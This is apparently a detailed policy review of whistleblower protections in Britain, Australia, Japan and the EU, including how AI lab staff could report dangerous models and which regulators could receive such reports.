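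For AI workers, the important category is danger to health and safety, because it does not require anyone to have broken a law. In Britain, the engineer in LawAI's bioweapon example could report the danger even if the release was legal. They might still have trouble persuading a tribunal that the harm was likely, since it depends on what a stranger does with the model. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government opened a consultation in October 2026 on whether the existing categories adequately cover AI risks.

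The conditions become stricter the further the report goes from the employer. In Britain, a "prescribed person" is a body that the government has listed to receive reports.

| Who receives the report | What the worker needs besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|
| The employer | Nothing more |
| A prescribed person | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
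| An outsider, such as a newspaper | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, a disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances, and one of four special circumstances |

There are four special circumstances for telling an outsider. The worker must expect punishment for going to the employer or a prescribed person, have already told one of them much the same thing, have no prescribed person to tell and expect the employer to destroy evidence, or be reporting an exceptionally serious failure, which the legislation does not define. An employer that ignores an internal report therefore makes it easier for the worker to go to the press lawfully, which gives managers some reason to respond.

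A worker who suffers retaliation can bring a claim in an employment tribunal. Since 1 October 2026 the time limit for most claims has been six months instead of three. Dismissed employees can also apply for interim relief, which can keep their pay going until the hearing, but they have only seven days to do so.

According to Paterson's *Whistleblowing Effectiveness Review*, around 4% of whistleblowing claims succeed, and legal costs can reach tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. Like the early Sarbanes-Oxley figures, the 4% figure excludes settlements.

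### What ordinary employers have to do

The 1998 Act does not require an ordinary employer to have a whistleblowing policy or a reporting channel, as Grant Thornton's government-commissioned review, *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), states. It also does not require the employer to investigate a report. The government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers* recommends policies and procedures, but even a company with thousands of staff can ignore this advice and still comply with the Act, as long as it does not punish anyone for a protected disclosure.

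Many employers have set up channels anyway. Grant Thornton found that regulation had driven this in some sectors, but that employers more generally did it because they thought channels were useful for finding problems. The firm could not tell whether the Act had contributed.

### The 2016 rules for banks and insurers

In 2013, after the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission called for a major change in how banks treated whistleblowers. Two regulators responded with rules: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Firms had to appoint a whistleblowers' champion by March 2016 and meet the remaining requirements by that September.

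The FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, the handbook chapter that contains the rules, applies to insurers and to banks other than small deposit-takers. A firm must run a channel that can handle anonymous and confidential reports, assess the concerns it receives, and take reasonable measures to prevent victimisation. It must also record each concern and its outcome, give the whistleblower feedback where feasible, and train staff, managers and the people who operate the channel. The firm's board must get a report at least once a year on how well the system works. The whistleblowers' champion, whom the FCA expects to be a non-executive director, is responsible for the system's independence and effectiveness but does not have to handle individual reports.

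The rules also require firms to tell staff in Britain that they can go to the FCA or PRA without reporting internally first. The 1998 Act voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and a bank must also state in every settlement agreement that nothing in the agreement prevents such a disclosure. The bank may not ask a departing worker to declare that they have made one, or to confirm that they know of nothing to report.

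If a firm contests a whistleblower's tribunal claim and loses, it must promptly tell the FCA, which may then question whether the firm and its managers are fit to operate. A firm that settles has no loss to report, so the rule gives firms another reason to settle the strongest claims quietly.

### What the banks changed

The FCA checked how banks had responded to the rules and published the results in November 2018 as *Retail and Wholesale Banking*. The review covers "a range of retail and some wholesale banks" and describes its findings with words such as "most" and "some" instead of numbers. Every bank reviewed had adopted or updated its policies after the rules were introduced, appointed a suitably senior and independent champion, and trained its staff. Few findings on whistleblower law show so directly that employers acted because of a rule.

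The banks had done less well on the parts that take effort. Most needed to improve how they documented investigations, and most gave managers and investigators the same training as everyone else. Some were preparing their first annual report for the board two years after the rules took effect. Some had wrongly told employees that they must raise a concern internally before contacting the FCA. An employee who believed this would underestimate the threat of external reporting.

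A few banks went further than the rules required. One monitored whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after an investigation, which could reveal poor appraisals and stalled careers that are hard to prove as retaliation when each is considered alone. At another, the champion contacted some whistleblowers to ask whether they had suffered for reporting.

The FCA concluded that its rules were helping banks handle concerns fairly and consistently. But it was judging its own rules, and it relied largely on policies, reports and training arrangements.

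### What finance workers experienced

Evidence from callers to the confidential advice line run by the charity Protect is less encouraging. Protect's *Silence in the City 2* (2020) examined 352 finance workers who contacted the line between January 2017 and December 2019, and compared them with callers in the charity's 2012 study. HR Magazine's *Rise in whistleblower victimisation calls for review to legislation* also compares them with callers from 2014 to 2016.

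| Share of finance callers who | Earlier callers | Callers in 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the concern with their employer | 78% (2012 study) | 93% |
| Raised it a second time | 20% (2012 study) | 30% |
| Suffered victimisation or discipline | 22% (2014–2016) | 31% |
| Resigned | 16% (2014–2016) | 12% |

The regulators wanted internal reporting to rise, but the rise does not show that employees used the new channels. Protect counted a conversation with a line manager as an internal report, and people had those conversations long before 2016. A more informative result is that 93% of the later callers knew about their employer's whistleblowing policy. By comparison, only a small minority of American federal employees in 1992 said their agency had told them their rights.

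About seven in ten callers had suffered some form of victimisation after reporting a concern, counting dismissals and resignations. When they complained about it, 58% of employers did nothing and 24% rejected the complaint. A third of callers said the employer had ignored the original concern. The Global Legal Post's *Financial whistleblowers 'not being listened to'* puts that figure at 77% in the 2012 study. Protect did not list a fall from 77% to 33% among the improvements it found, which suggests that the two figures measure different things. If they were comparable, the fall would be the best evidence in favour of the rules.

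None of these percentages describes finance workers in general, because people tend to call an advice line when something has gone wrong. A percentage could also worsen while conditions improved. Suppose 100 victimised workers once called, along with 350 others who only wanted to know how to raise a concern, so that 22% of callers were victims. If better workplace policies then answered most of the second group's questions, 90 victims and 200 others might call. The share of victims would rise to 31% although their number had fallen. The sample also seems to cover the whole finance sector, including firms that the rules do not bind, which would make any effect of the rules harder to detect.

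### Whether a right to sue or a duty does more

The whistleblowing rules for banks have a better record than the 1998 Act of changing employers' policies and reporting channels. Every bank in the FCA's review changed its policies after 2016, while Grant Thornton could not attribute any particular employer's channel to the Act. Banks were also under pressure from scandals and from new rules that made senior managers personally accountable, so the whistleblowing rules may not be the only reason their policies changed. Neither the rules nor the Act has clearly changed how employers treat whistleblowers.

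The earlier example of the engineer gives another reason to prefer a duty, if it works. Raising the chance of a fix from 10% to 15% would do as much for the engineer as cutting the unrecovered loss from 90% to 60%. A tribunal system in which about 4% of claims succeed is unlikely to reduce the loss that much. A channel that investigates properly might raise the chance of a fix enough, but a third of Protect's callers evidently did not have one.

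A regulator can also act where no worker has sued. *A cultural shift is needed to believe the whistleblower* (Laming and Ching, 2018) describes how regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in May 2018 after he tried to unmask a whistleblower. The FCA was heavily criticised for its treatment of Staley, but a tribunal would have been little use, because a person who wants to stay anonymous can hardly bring a claim. Protect thought many firms had treated the rules as a box-ticking exercise, and asked the regulators to hold managers to account in credible cases of victimisation.

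### The 2025 review and the reforms since

Comparing banks with similar companies outside the rules would help to settle the question, but Grant Thornton's terms of reference excluded sector-specific arrangements, including those for finance. Its researchers read 67 publications, held six focus groups and interviewed 14 whistleblowers, 13 representatives of prescribed persons and eight employers. They had wanted more employers, but few agreed to take part. They also tried to extract information from six years of tribunal judgments with a generative AI model, but abandoned the results as too inaccurate, so the review has no equivalent of Moberly's count of the reasons American claims failed.

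The review reached no overall verdict on the law. It warned that its evidence was mostly negative, partly because workers whose employers quietly fixed the problem are hard to find. But Kate Dearden, the minister responsible, accepted in November 2025 that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025).

Campaigners had by then tried to use the Employment Rights Bill to put duties on employers. Protect (2025) proposed requiring every employer to take reasonable steps to investigate whistleblowing concerns, and larger employers to run a reporting channel. The House of Lords added a duty to investigate to the bill. Another amendment, in Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025), would have created an Office of the Whistleblower to set and enforce minimum standards for employers' procedures.

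The Employment Rights Act 2025 made a much smaller change to whistleblowing law. It added sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing from 6 April 2026, according to the government factsheet *Employment Rights Act 2025*. Workers could already argue that harassment fell under another heading, such as health and safety, so the main gain was clarity. The government is also preparing limits on non-disclosure agreements, which the Department for Business and Trade expects to take effect in 2027 (*Implementing the Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). These limits concern harassment and discrimination, and would do little for an engineer worried about an AI model.

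In October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade revived the idea of a duty in its consultation *Whistleblowing* (2026), which runs until 8 January 2027. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, the consultation considers requiring private employers with 50 or more employees to maintain effective procedures, explain them in a policy and follow up reports, with civil penalties for those that do not. Employers would have to take reasonable steps to assess a concern, but would not need to investigate every one formally.

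The threshold matters for AI because a small company can train or test powerful models. Protect's version would also have covered employers with a turnover of £10 million or more, so a developer with 40 staff and large revenues would have a duty under Protect's plan but might not under the government's.

Tribunal claims have risen steeply, and the experts quoted in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) disagree about why. Possible reasons include better speak-up channels, poor corporate governance and AI tools that make complaints quicker to write. Better channels would be an odd explanation on their own, since a worker goes to a tribunal only after alleging harm.

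### How a body becomes a prescribed person

A body becomes a prescribed person when a minister adds it to a list by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. The Security Industry Authority (SIA), which regulates private security companies, is a recent example. Ministers laid the instrument before Parliament on 1 May 2026 and it took effect on 2 June, according to the SIA's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026). Until then, a guard who told the SIA about unlicensed colleagues would have been protected only if they met the strict conditions for telling an outsider.

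The SIA consulted Protect, published guidance for workers and redesigned its reporting form to collect information that investigators could use. Its chief executive also said publicly that the SIA expects security companies to let staff raise concerns openly and to look into them fairly, though designation does not itself create a duty for employers.

Becoming a prescribed person also gives the body no new powers to investigate. A prescribed person uses the powers it already has. Where those allow, the government's guidance says it can encourage employers to adopt whistleblowing policies. An AI body's advice to companies would have to start there. The body's firmest new obligation is to publish an annual report giving the number of qualifying disclosures it received, the number on which it decided to act, the kinds of action it took and how the information affected its work. Reports cover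 the year to 31 March and are due within six months, so the SIA's first should appear by the end of September 2027.

The report must not contain details that could identify the whistleblower or the employer. A regulator that oversees thousands of companies can easily meet this requirement. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a one-line description of a dangerous test result could reveal where it came from.

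Workers often expect more from prescribed persons than these bodies can give. Some of the whistleblowers Grant Thornton interviewed were surprised to learn that most prescribed persons have no remit to deal with retaliation. These bodies may also be unable to tell workers what happened to their reports. In its *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022*, the FCA acknowledged complaints about its limited feedback and explained that financial services law requires it to keep much of what it learns from firms confidential. Workers may therefore never learn that a report led to action.

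### Whom a British AI worker can tell

No prescribed person covers frontier AI risks. The government's list, *Whistleblowing*, as updated on 26 November 2025, includes regulators for nuclear sites, aviation, food and dozens of other fields, but none for advanced AI models. The AI Security Institute, the government's specialist in such models, is not on it. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) named whistleblower protection as one of ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety.

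Some listed bodies cover some of the concerns an AI worker might report. A worker could tell the Information Commissioner about misuse of personal data, or the communications regulator Ofcom about a service that the Online Safety Act covers. The Health and Safety Executive's remit extends to public safety "in connection with the activities of persons at work". An engineer might reasonably believe that this includes releasing a dangerous model, and the law requires only a reasonable belief about remit. But the Health and Safety Executive is best known for inspecting workplaces, and it is hard to see what it would do with a bioweapons evaluation.

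The AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a research organisation within government and tests leading models before release, would know how to handle a disclosure. But it cannot compel companies to engage with it or to act on its findings, as the Substack writer oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Bodies on the list of prescribed persons usually have some oversight of their sector, according to the government's earlier *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*. However, the list already includes a children's charity, the NSPCC, so ministers could probably add the institute if they wanted to.

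It is harder to say whether they should, because companies give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily and might give less if it also collected complaints from their staff. For the same reason, oliritchie favours a separate AI regulator, with strict limits on what the institute could pass to it. A separate regulator would need its own technical staff to evaluate the disclosures it received.

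An engineer at a London AI lab currently has good legal protection for reporting a dangerous model internally, but much weaker protection for taking the same report to the institute. Because the institute is not a prescribed person, the engineer would probably need to have told the employer first, or to convince a tribunal that the failure was exceptionally serious. One option in the October consultation is to drop the requirement that a worker believe a report to a prescribed person is substantially true. That would help AI staff, who will often have only part of the evidence, but only once there is a prescribed person for them to tell.

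## Australia and Japan: regulators that tell employers their duties and check

Outside finance, Britain mostly leaves employers to decide whether to have a whistleblowing policy. Australia requires larger companies to have one, and Japan requires larger employers to run a reporting channel. In both countries a regulator also told employers what the law required and later checked what they had done. If informing employers changes their behaviour, the effect should be visible there. The evidence is better than in most countries but has gaps. Japan surveyed employers before and after its reform but has less evidence about workers. Australia has a large staff survey from before its reform and company data from after it, which measure different things.

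### What Australian companies had to write down

Australia rewrote the whistleblower provisions of its Corporations Act in 2019, and the new protections have applied to companies of any size since 1 July that year. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) explains that they cover former employees, contractors and people who report anonymously, and that compensation has no upper limit. A worker who alleges retaliation must point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility of it, and the company must then prove otherwise. A company may also owe compensation if it failed in a duty to stop someone else from harming the whistleblower.

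The Act protects reports of misconduct or "an improper state of affairs", and gives danger to the public as one example. An engineer worried about a dangerous but legal AI model might therefore be protected. But according to *Where to from here?* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Mallesons, courts seem to have been narrowing the phrase towards matters at the core of some regulator's work. It is unsettled whether safety concerns count. If the narrow reading prevails, the engineer would need to find a regulator whose job includes dangerous models.

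Since 1 January 2020, public companies, trustees of pension funds and large private companies have also needed a written whistleblower policy. A private company is large if it meets at least two of three tests: annual revenue of A$50 million, assets of A$25 million, and 100 employees. An AI developer with 40 staff would therefore need a policy if it met the revenue and asset tests. The policy must be available to staff and say what protections exist, who can receive a report, and how the company will investigate, support the whistleblower and treat the people accused fairly.

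The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, published Regulatory Guide 270 in November 2019 to explain these duties. The guide also recommends practices that the Act does not require. According to Mallesons' *Corporate whistleblower programs*, ASIC wants a policy that suits the size and complexity of the business, is backed by working procedures and has a tone that encourages reports. ASIC also suggests that companies ask staff whether the policy works.

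### What ASIC found when it read the policies

In the 2020–21 financial year, at least seven months after publishing the guide, ASIC read 102 company policies. ASIC commissioner Hughes (2021) reported in *Whistleblower policies and the compliance gap* that most did not fully address the legal requirements. Hughes gave the share of policies with particular defects but no exact overall figure.

| Defect | Share of the 102 policies |
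|---|---|
| Did not fully describe who can receive a protected report | Nearly half |
| Did not adequately summarise the conditions for protection | 40% |
| Gave incomplete or inaccurate information about the protections | Around a third |
| Mentioned no way of monitoring whether the policy works (not a legal requirement) | Close to a third |

The gap about recipients weakens the threat of external reporting. These policies tended to list only the company's own or preferred channels, so a reader might not learn that the law also protects reports to ASIC. Some encouraged staff to talk to their manager first, without warning that the conversation might not qualify for protection. American federal employees had faced a similar risk under the *Huffman* ruling.

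So a free, detailed guide had not been enough to get most of these companies to comply. They had some excuse, because the pandemic began within weeks of the deadline. ASIC (2021) described the sample as "select", so the shares may not hold for companies in general.

ASIC responded in October 2021 with an open letter, *Letter to CEOs on whistleblower policies* (2021), which asked chief executives to discuss the defects within their companies, check their own policies for them, fix any they found and read the guide. ASIC had already measured the defects, so it could have tested the letter's effect by reading the same policies again a year or two later. Hughes said that ASIC was planning another review of policies, but none appears in ASIC's (2025) summary of its whistleblowing work, and the published record does not show whether the letter worked.

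### From having a policy to using it

ASIC's *Good practices for handling whistleblower disclosures* (2023) describes how seven firms handled reports. ASIC found that thoughtful, well-publicised programmes received useful reports and gave the companies a chance to deal with problems early. Other companies can copy these examples, but a review of seven targeted firms cannot establish what is typical or whether the programmes caused these benefits.

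ASIC (2025) received answers from 134 companies to a questionnaire covering the year to June 2025. It chose the companies mostly at random within quotas for industry, size and type, and did not verify their answers. Every company said its policy explained how it would support and protect whistleblowers, but 30 (22%) received no reports, including six with more than 2,500 employees. Only 75 received at least one report that they judged to meet the Act's conditions, so 44% recognised no protected disclosures that year. Thirteen companies accounted for nearly three quarters of the 8,095 reports. At about two thirds of companies, the most common subject was a workplace dispute or mistreatment.

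Companies that kept reminding staff about the policy received more reports. The table gives the median number of reports per 100 employees.

| Employees | No training | Training on joining only | Training on joining and regularly afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 1,000–2,499 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 2,500–4,999 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 or more | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

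ASIC took this to show that well-informed staff are more likely to speak up. That is plausible, especially as the pattern appears at companies of every size. However, only about 11 of the 134 companies offered no training, so each figure in that column describes very few companies. Good managers may account for part of the pattern, as with the American hotline records. They may also set up a web page for reports, which could just record concerns that staff would otherwise have mentioned to a manager informally.

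Unlisted companies had a median of 0.09 reports per 100 employees, against 0.26 at listed companies, and the gap remained when ASIC compared companies of similar size. The Act imposes the same duties on both, so something other than the law, such as pressure from investors, evidently strongly affects how much effort companies make.

Reports to ASIC itself rose more sharply, from an average of 227 a year in the three years before the reform to 745 in the next three and 727 in the three after that, according to Mallesons. The share that ASIC closed without further action fell slightly, from 94% to 91%. On those figures, the number that led to further action rose from about 14 a year to about 65. Protection brought in many false reports in the laboratory games, so it is mildly reassuring that the average quality of reports to ASIC did not fall as their number tripled.

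The reform probably caused part of the increase, as Hughes argued, but it also widened the definition of a whistleblower, so some people in the later figures might have written to ASIC before 2019 without being counted. A public inquiry into misconduct at Australian banks had also made headlines through 2018 and early 2019. These are external reports, which could have risen because employees trusted the law more or because their employers were still ignoring them.

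ASIC's guidance has not made the law easy for companies to apply. In July 2026 Mallesons surveyed 45 of its clients, and only 11% considered the available regulatory and internal guidance fully adequate. About 62% reported some confusion over who in the organisation could receive a protected report. However, 77% said they treated borderline cases as protected to a moderate or large extent. Clients of a large law firm are probably better advised than most companies, so other companies may well be more confused.

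### What staff said before the reform

The best evidence from Australian employees comes from *Whistling While They Work 2*, a research project led by Griffith University. It surveyed 699 organisations about their whistleblowing procedures in 2016, and then 17,778 people at 46 Australian and New Zealand organisations in 2017 and 2018. Both surveys describe conditions before the new protections began.

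Among people who had seen wrongdoing, 69% in businesses and non-profits had reported it, compared with 74% in the public sector. Brown cautioned that the organisations were probably not representative, since most already had a strong interest in whistleblowing. Even in these organisations, 81.6% of whistleblowers had faced negative repercussions at work and 42% had been treated unfairly, according to Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions*.

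The gap between sectors was small even though Australian laws had required public agencies to have whistleblowing procedures since 1994, long before companies faced a similar duty. If compulsory procedures greatly increased reporting, one might expect the public sector to have been further ahead. But only ten businesses and non-profits took part in the staff survey, and companies that volunteer may have built good procedures without being required to.

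Compulsory procedures had not guaranteed fair treatment either. A later analysis from the project covered more than 1,300 cases at 33 organisations, 29 of them in the public sector. More than half of the whistleblowers who suffered serious repercussions had received no remedy, according to Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection, new research shows* (2021). Repeating the staff survey at the same companies could show whether the 2019 law led to fairer treatment.

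### TerraCom

ASIC can sue companies that harm whistleblowers, but it took more than three years to bring its first case, which was against TerraCom, a Queensland coal producer. A former employee had alleged that the company was involved in falsifying coal quality results. In early 2020 TerraCom responded with two stock exchange announcements and an open letter in two national newspapers, saying that the allegations were false and had been independently investigated. But the investigation had partly supported the whistleblower, according to LeapRate's *TerraCom Fined $7.5 Million in ASIC Whistleblower Case*.

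In February 2023, ASIC sued TerraCom and four of its current and former directors and executives (ASIC, 2023). TerraCom eventually admitted that its statements had harmed the whistleblower. In August 2025, the Federal Court ordered it to pay an agreed penalty of A$7.5 million, plus A$1 million towards ASIC's costs (HSF Kramer, *Federal Court sets the penalty for victimisation*, 2025). The court had earlier dismissed the case against the individuals, whom ASIC had accused of letting false or misleading information reach the stock exchange and of breaching their duties of care.

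The case should make companies think harder before they attack a whistleblower in public. TerraCom was penalised for what it said about a former employee, which an employer might not have thought of as retaliation. The case is less likely to worry individual executives, since the company paid the penalty and the executives won. The penalty came five and a half years after the statements. It also came after the period covered by ASIC's questionnaire, so the questionnaire cannot show whether the penalty changed anything.

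Workers seeking compensation have done worse. In *5th National Whistleblowing Symposium keynote speech and Q&A, Sydney*, Mulino (2026), the minister responsible for the corporate regime, cited a 2023 finding that courts had ordered compensation for just one whistleblower in three decades of Australian whistleblower laws. Mulino also doubted that legislation alone could fix the culture of organisations. The government is reviewing the 2019 reform, and Treasury's *Terms of Reference* include whether the reform encourages disclosures and discourages misconduct.

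### Japan's duty to run a channel

Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act dates from 2004, and for years the government relied on voluntary guidelines to persuade employers to set up reporting channels. After a series of scandals at large companies, parliament amended the Act in 2020. Since 1 June 2022, employers with more than 300 regular workers have had to run a system for receiving, investigating and acting on internal reports. Smaller employers only have to make an effort to do so.

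Employers covered by the full duty must also name the staff who handle reports. It is an offence for these staff to leak a whistleblower's identity, punishable by a fine of up to ¥300,000 (roughly $2,000). The law originally set no criminal penalty for an employer that named no one. In its December 2024 report, the government's expert panel on whistleblower protection (公益通報者保護制度検討会) pointed out that this gave employers a reason not to comply, because no one at such an employer would be bound by the duty of secrecy.

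The Consumer Affairs Agency, which administers the Act, sets out the detailed requirements in binding guidelines. The reporting channel must work across departments and be independent of senior management. Employers must keep people with a conflict of interest out of investigations, tell whistleblowers what action they took, prevent attempts to identify them, and teach staff how the system works. If an employer doesn't meet these requirements, the agency can demand information, give guidance, issue a recommendation and publicise a refusal to follow it.

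The Act protects a narrower range of reports than Australia's or Britain's. It covers only wrongdoing punishable by a criminal penalty or an administrative fine under one of about 500 listed laws. The Act would not protect an engineer in Tokyo who reports a dangerous AI model unless the company is also breaking one of those laws.

### What Japanese employers changed

The Consumer Affairs Agency surveyed employers in the 2016 financial year and again in December 2023, about 18 months after the duty began. The table uses the agency's summary of the later survey, *民間事業者の内部通報対応* (2024).

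| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers with more than 300 staff that had a channel | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| Employers with 300 or fewer staff that had a channel | 26.3% | 46.9% |
| Employers with a channel that received no reports in a year | 41.6% | 30.0% |
| Employers with more than 3,000 staff and a channel that received over 30 reports | 28.9% | 56.7% |
| Employers with a channel that named internal reports as a way they discover wrongdoing | 58.8% | 76.8% |

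The smaller employers, which had no binding duty, are the closest thing to a comparison group. The share with a reporting channel rose by 21 percentage points among them and by 10 points among the larger employers, which seems to weaken the case for a duty. But most of the larger employers already had a channel, so they had less room to improve. The share without a channel fell by about half among the larger employers, from 18.0% to 8.5%, and by a little over a quarter among the smaller ones, from 73.7% to 53.1%. The binding duty looks more effective on this second measure, though the answer should not depend so much on which measure is used.

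Employers' own explanations are more persuasive. About half of the smaller employers without a reporting channel said they had none because the law only required them to make an effort. Among the larger employers without one, 40% said they did not know how to set it up. A binding law might get the smaller employers to set up channels, while practical guidance might be enough for many of the larger ones.

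Other pressures also encouraged employers to open channels. Japan's Corporate Governance Code separately calls for listed companies to have them, as the law firm DT Legal noted in *企業不祥事における内部通報制度の実効性に関する調査・分析業務 調査報告書* (2024), a study of corporate scandals for the agency. In 2023 almost every listed company with more than 300 staff had a channel, compared with 83% of unlisted employers of that size, although the Act treats both groups alike. In the seven years between the surveys, there were also several scandals and employers took on new duties to deal with workplace bullying, which may have brought more complaints into the same channels. Only about a third of employers answered the 2023 survey, and the agency acknowledged that those with good systems may have been more willing to reply.

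The later respondents were also larger. Employers with more than 300 staff made up about 64% of those with channels in 2016 and 71% in 2023, which would reduce the share receiving no reports even if employers of a given size were no more likely to receive one. The figures for employers with more than 3,000 staff largely avoid this problem, and they show that the share receiving more than 30 reports nearly doubled. Use of the channels seems to have grown at the biggest employers, whatever the cause.

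In *第4回適時調査 内部通報制度の整備状況* (2024), the Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association surveyed 3,058 companies. Almost all (97%) had an internal reporting channel, but fewer had measures to inform and educate staff (72%) or to exclude conflicts of interest from the handling of reports (68%).

### What Japanese workers knew

The agency also surveyed 10,000 workers and published the results in February 2024. Among those at employers with more than 300 staff, 45.6% knew that their workplace had a reporting channel. Since about nine in ten such employers said they had one, roughly half of the workers who had a channel apparently did not know about it. This estimate is approximate because employers and workers were sampled separately, but the gap is too large for sampling to explain.

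Among workers who understood the system well, 53.7% said they would report a serious breach of the law at work, and 18.3% had reported some kind of breach. Among workers who did not know about the system, the figures were 9.2% and 1.8%. Three quarters of the well-informed group had learned about it through training or notices at work. As in the American surveys, training cannot explain the whole difference, because people also learn the rules by reporting.

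Workers who were unwilling to report most often said they would stay silent because they did not know whom to tell. Half of those who would definitely not report a serious breach gave this reason. A notice can easily fix that problem. The American federal employees who thought nothing would be done needed evidence that their managers would act.

It is much harder to tell whether awareness or trust improved after 2022. When the expert panel assessed the reform, it compared employers' answers with those from 2016 but gave workers' answers only for 2023. In a commercial poll, *第２回「企業のコンプライアンス」に関するアンケート結果* (2024), the research firm Interwired found that 36.7% of respondents said their company had a channel, the same as in its previous poll. More of them than before trusted the channel and said they would use it. Two commercial polls are weak evidence for a trend, but the unchanged share is consistent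 with staff not having noticed many of the new channels.

### Employers that knew and did nothing

In July 2023 a scandal broke at Bigmotor, one of Japan's largest used-car dealers. The Consumer Affairs Agency found that the company did not know about the Act and had not set up the system it required. The agency used its powers under the amended Act for the first time to demand information from the company and give it guidance. It then produced a kit for employers with a five-minute video for executives, a pamphlet, and a video and leaflet for staff, and publicised the kit in a notice to other government bodies, *公益通報者保護制度の広報資料の周知について（依頼）* (2023).

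But about 58% of the employers that had not named responsible staff knew they were required to. In March 2024 the agency asked 2,373 unlisted employers with more than 300 staff about this duty. Some 82% knew about it and had complied, 11% knew but had not complied, and 8% did not know about it. Roughly half of those that knew but had not complied said there was no particular problem because information already went straight to managers, but an employee with a complaint about a manager would fear that arrangement.

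Some employers were similarly complacent about informing their staff. About 14% of those that answered had not told staff that retaliation was illegal, most often because they thought it too obvious to mention. The videos might persuade employers that did not know about the duty, but the agency had little besides bad publicity to put pressure on the others.

### The 2025 amendment

Parliament amended the Act again in June 2025 to deal with this. The lawyer Masayuki Watanabe notes in *改正公益通報者保護法の指針・指針解説を踏まえた実務対応* (2026) that a cabinet order set the start date as 1 December 2026. The new rules have therefore only just come into force.

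The agency can now order an employer with more than 300 staff to name the people who handle reports. Ignoring the order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to ¥300,000, according to the lawyer Endo's *コンプライアンス担当者の今後の課題と対応を考える Part.７* (2026). The amendment also forbids employers to obstruct reports or try to identify the whistleblower without good reason, and the Act itself now requires them to tell staff about the reporting system.

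The larger change concerns retaliation. According to the government's outline of the Act, *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026), an individual who dismisses or disciplines a worker for a protected report now faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000, and the company faces a fine of up to ¥30 million. If the dismissal or discipline comes within a year of the report, the law presumes the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise.

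A fine of ¥30 million (about $200,000) is trivial for a frontier AI developer, and well under half the annual pay of the engineer in the earlier example. The manager who signs the dismissal may be more concerned about the threat of prison. But the presumption does not cover a hostile transfer or a stalled promotion, and the American surveys suggest that managers may turn to these methods when dismissal becomes risky.

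The agency started telling employers about the changes almost a year ahead, asking trade associations in December 2025 to inform their members (*公益通報者保護法の改正について（協力依頼）*, 2025). By June 2026 it was offering speakers for the associations' briefings, a set of questions and answers, and a telephone line for questions about the law, but not for reports. If the agency repeats its worker survey in a year or two, the key figure will be the share of staff at larger employers who know that they have a reporting channel, which was 45.6% in the earlier survey.

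## European Union: the Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

Unlike Britain, Australia and Japan, the European Union has a public body that specialises in AI and takes reports from AI company staff. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also expressly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. This protection comes from the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which is older and much broader than the AI Act. A directive sets minimum standards that each of the 27 member states must write into its own law.

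### What employers have to do

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires private employers with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. Member states can extend this duty to smaller employers whose activities are risky enough, particularly for the environment or public health. A government could therefore try to apply the duty to an AI developer with 40 staff.

The employer has seven days to acknowledge a report. An impartial person or department must then follow up diligently and, within three months of the acknowledgment, tell the worker what the employer has done or plans to do, and why. Sarbanes-Oxley sets no deadline for a reply, and Britain's rules for banks require feedback only where feasible. But the EU directive doesn't require the employer to fix the problem within the three months, so an employer that spends that time investigating and then describes its next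 steps has probably complied.

EU law also requires employers to explain clearly how to report to the authorities. Many of the Australian policies that ASIC read had gaps in this information.

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, personal data and network security. It also covers breaches that are very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. To be protected, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope. The Directive does not cover a danger that neither breaks an EU rule nor defeats the purpose of one, unless a member state has extended its own law to include it.

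The Whistleblower Directive also protects contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues or relatives who could face retaliation because of someone else's report. At an AI company, it could cover an outside red-teamer working under contract.

### Going outside the company

Workers can report a breach directly to a public authority. Member states must encourage them to report internally first, but only where the employer could deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation.

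The conditions for going public are stricter. A worker can do so if they have already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting to the employer, and no appropriate action followed within the time allowed. A worker can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for instance because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

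A worker who alleges retaliation has to prove only that they made the report and then suffered some harm. The court must presume that the report caused the harm, and whoever took the harmful measure must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This rule favors workers more than the Sarbanes-Oxley test does, and it is broader than Japan's new presumption because it has no time limit and covers poor appraisals, transfers and withheld promotions.

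Workers cannot sign these rights away in any agreement. Someone who reports a breach is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

### What authorities have to publish and advise

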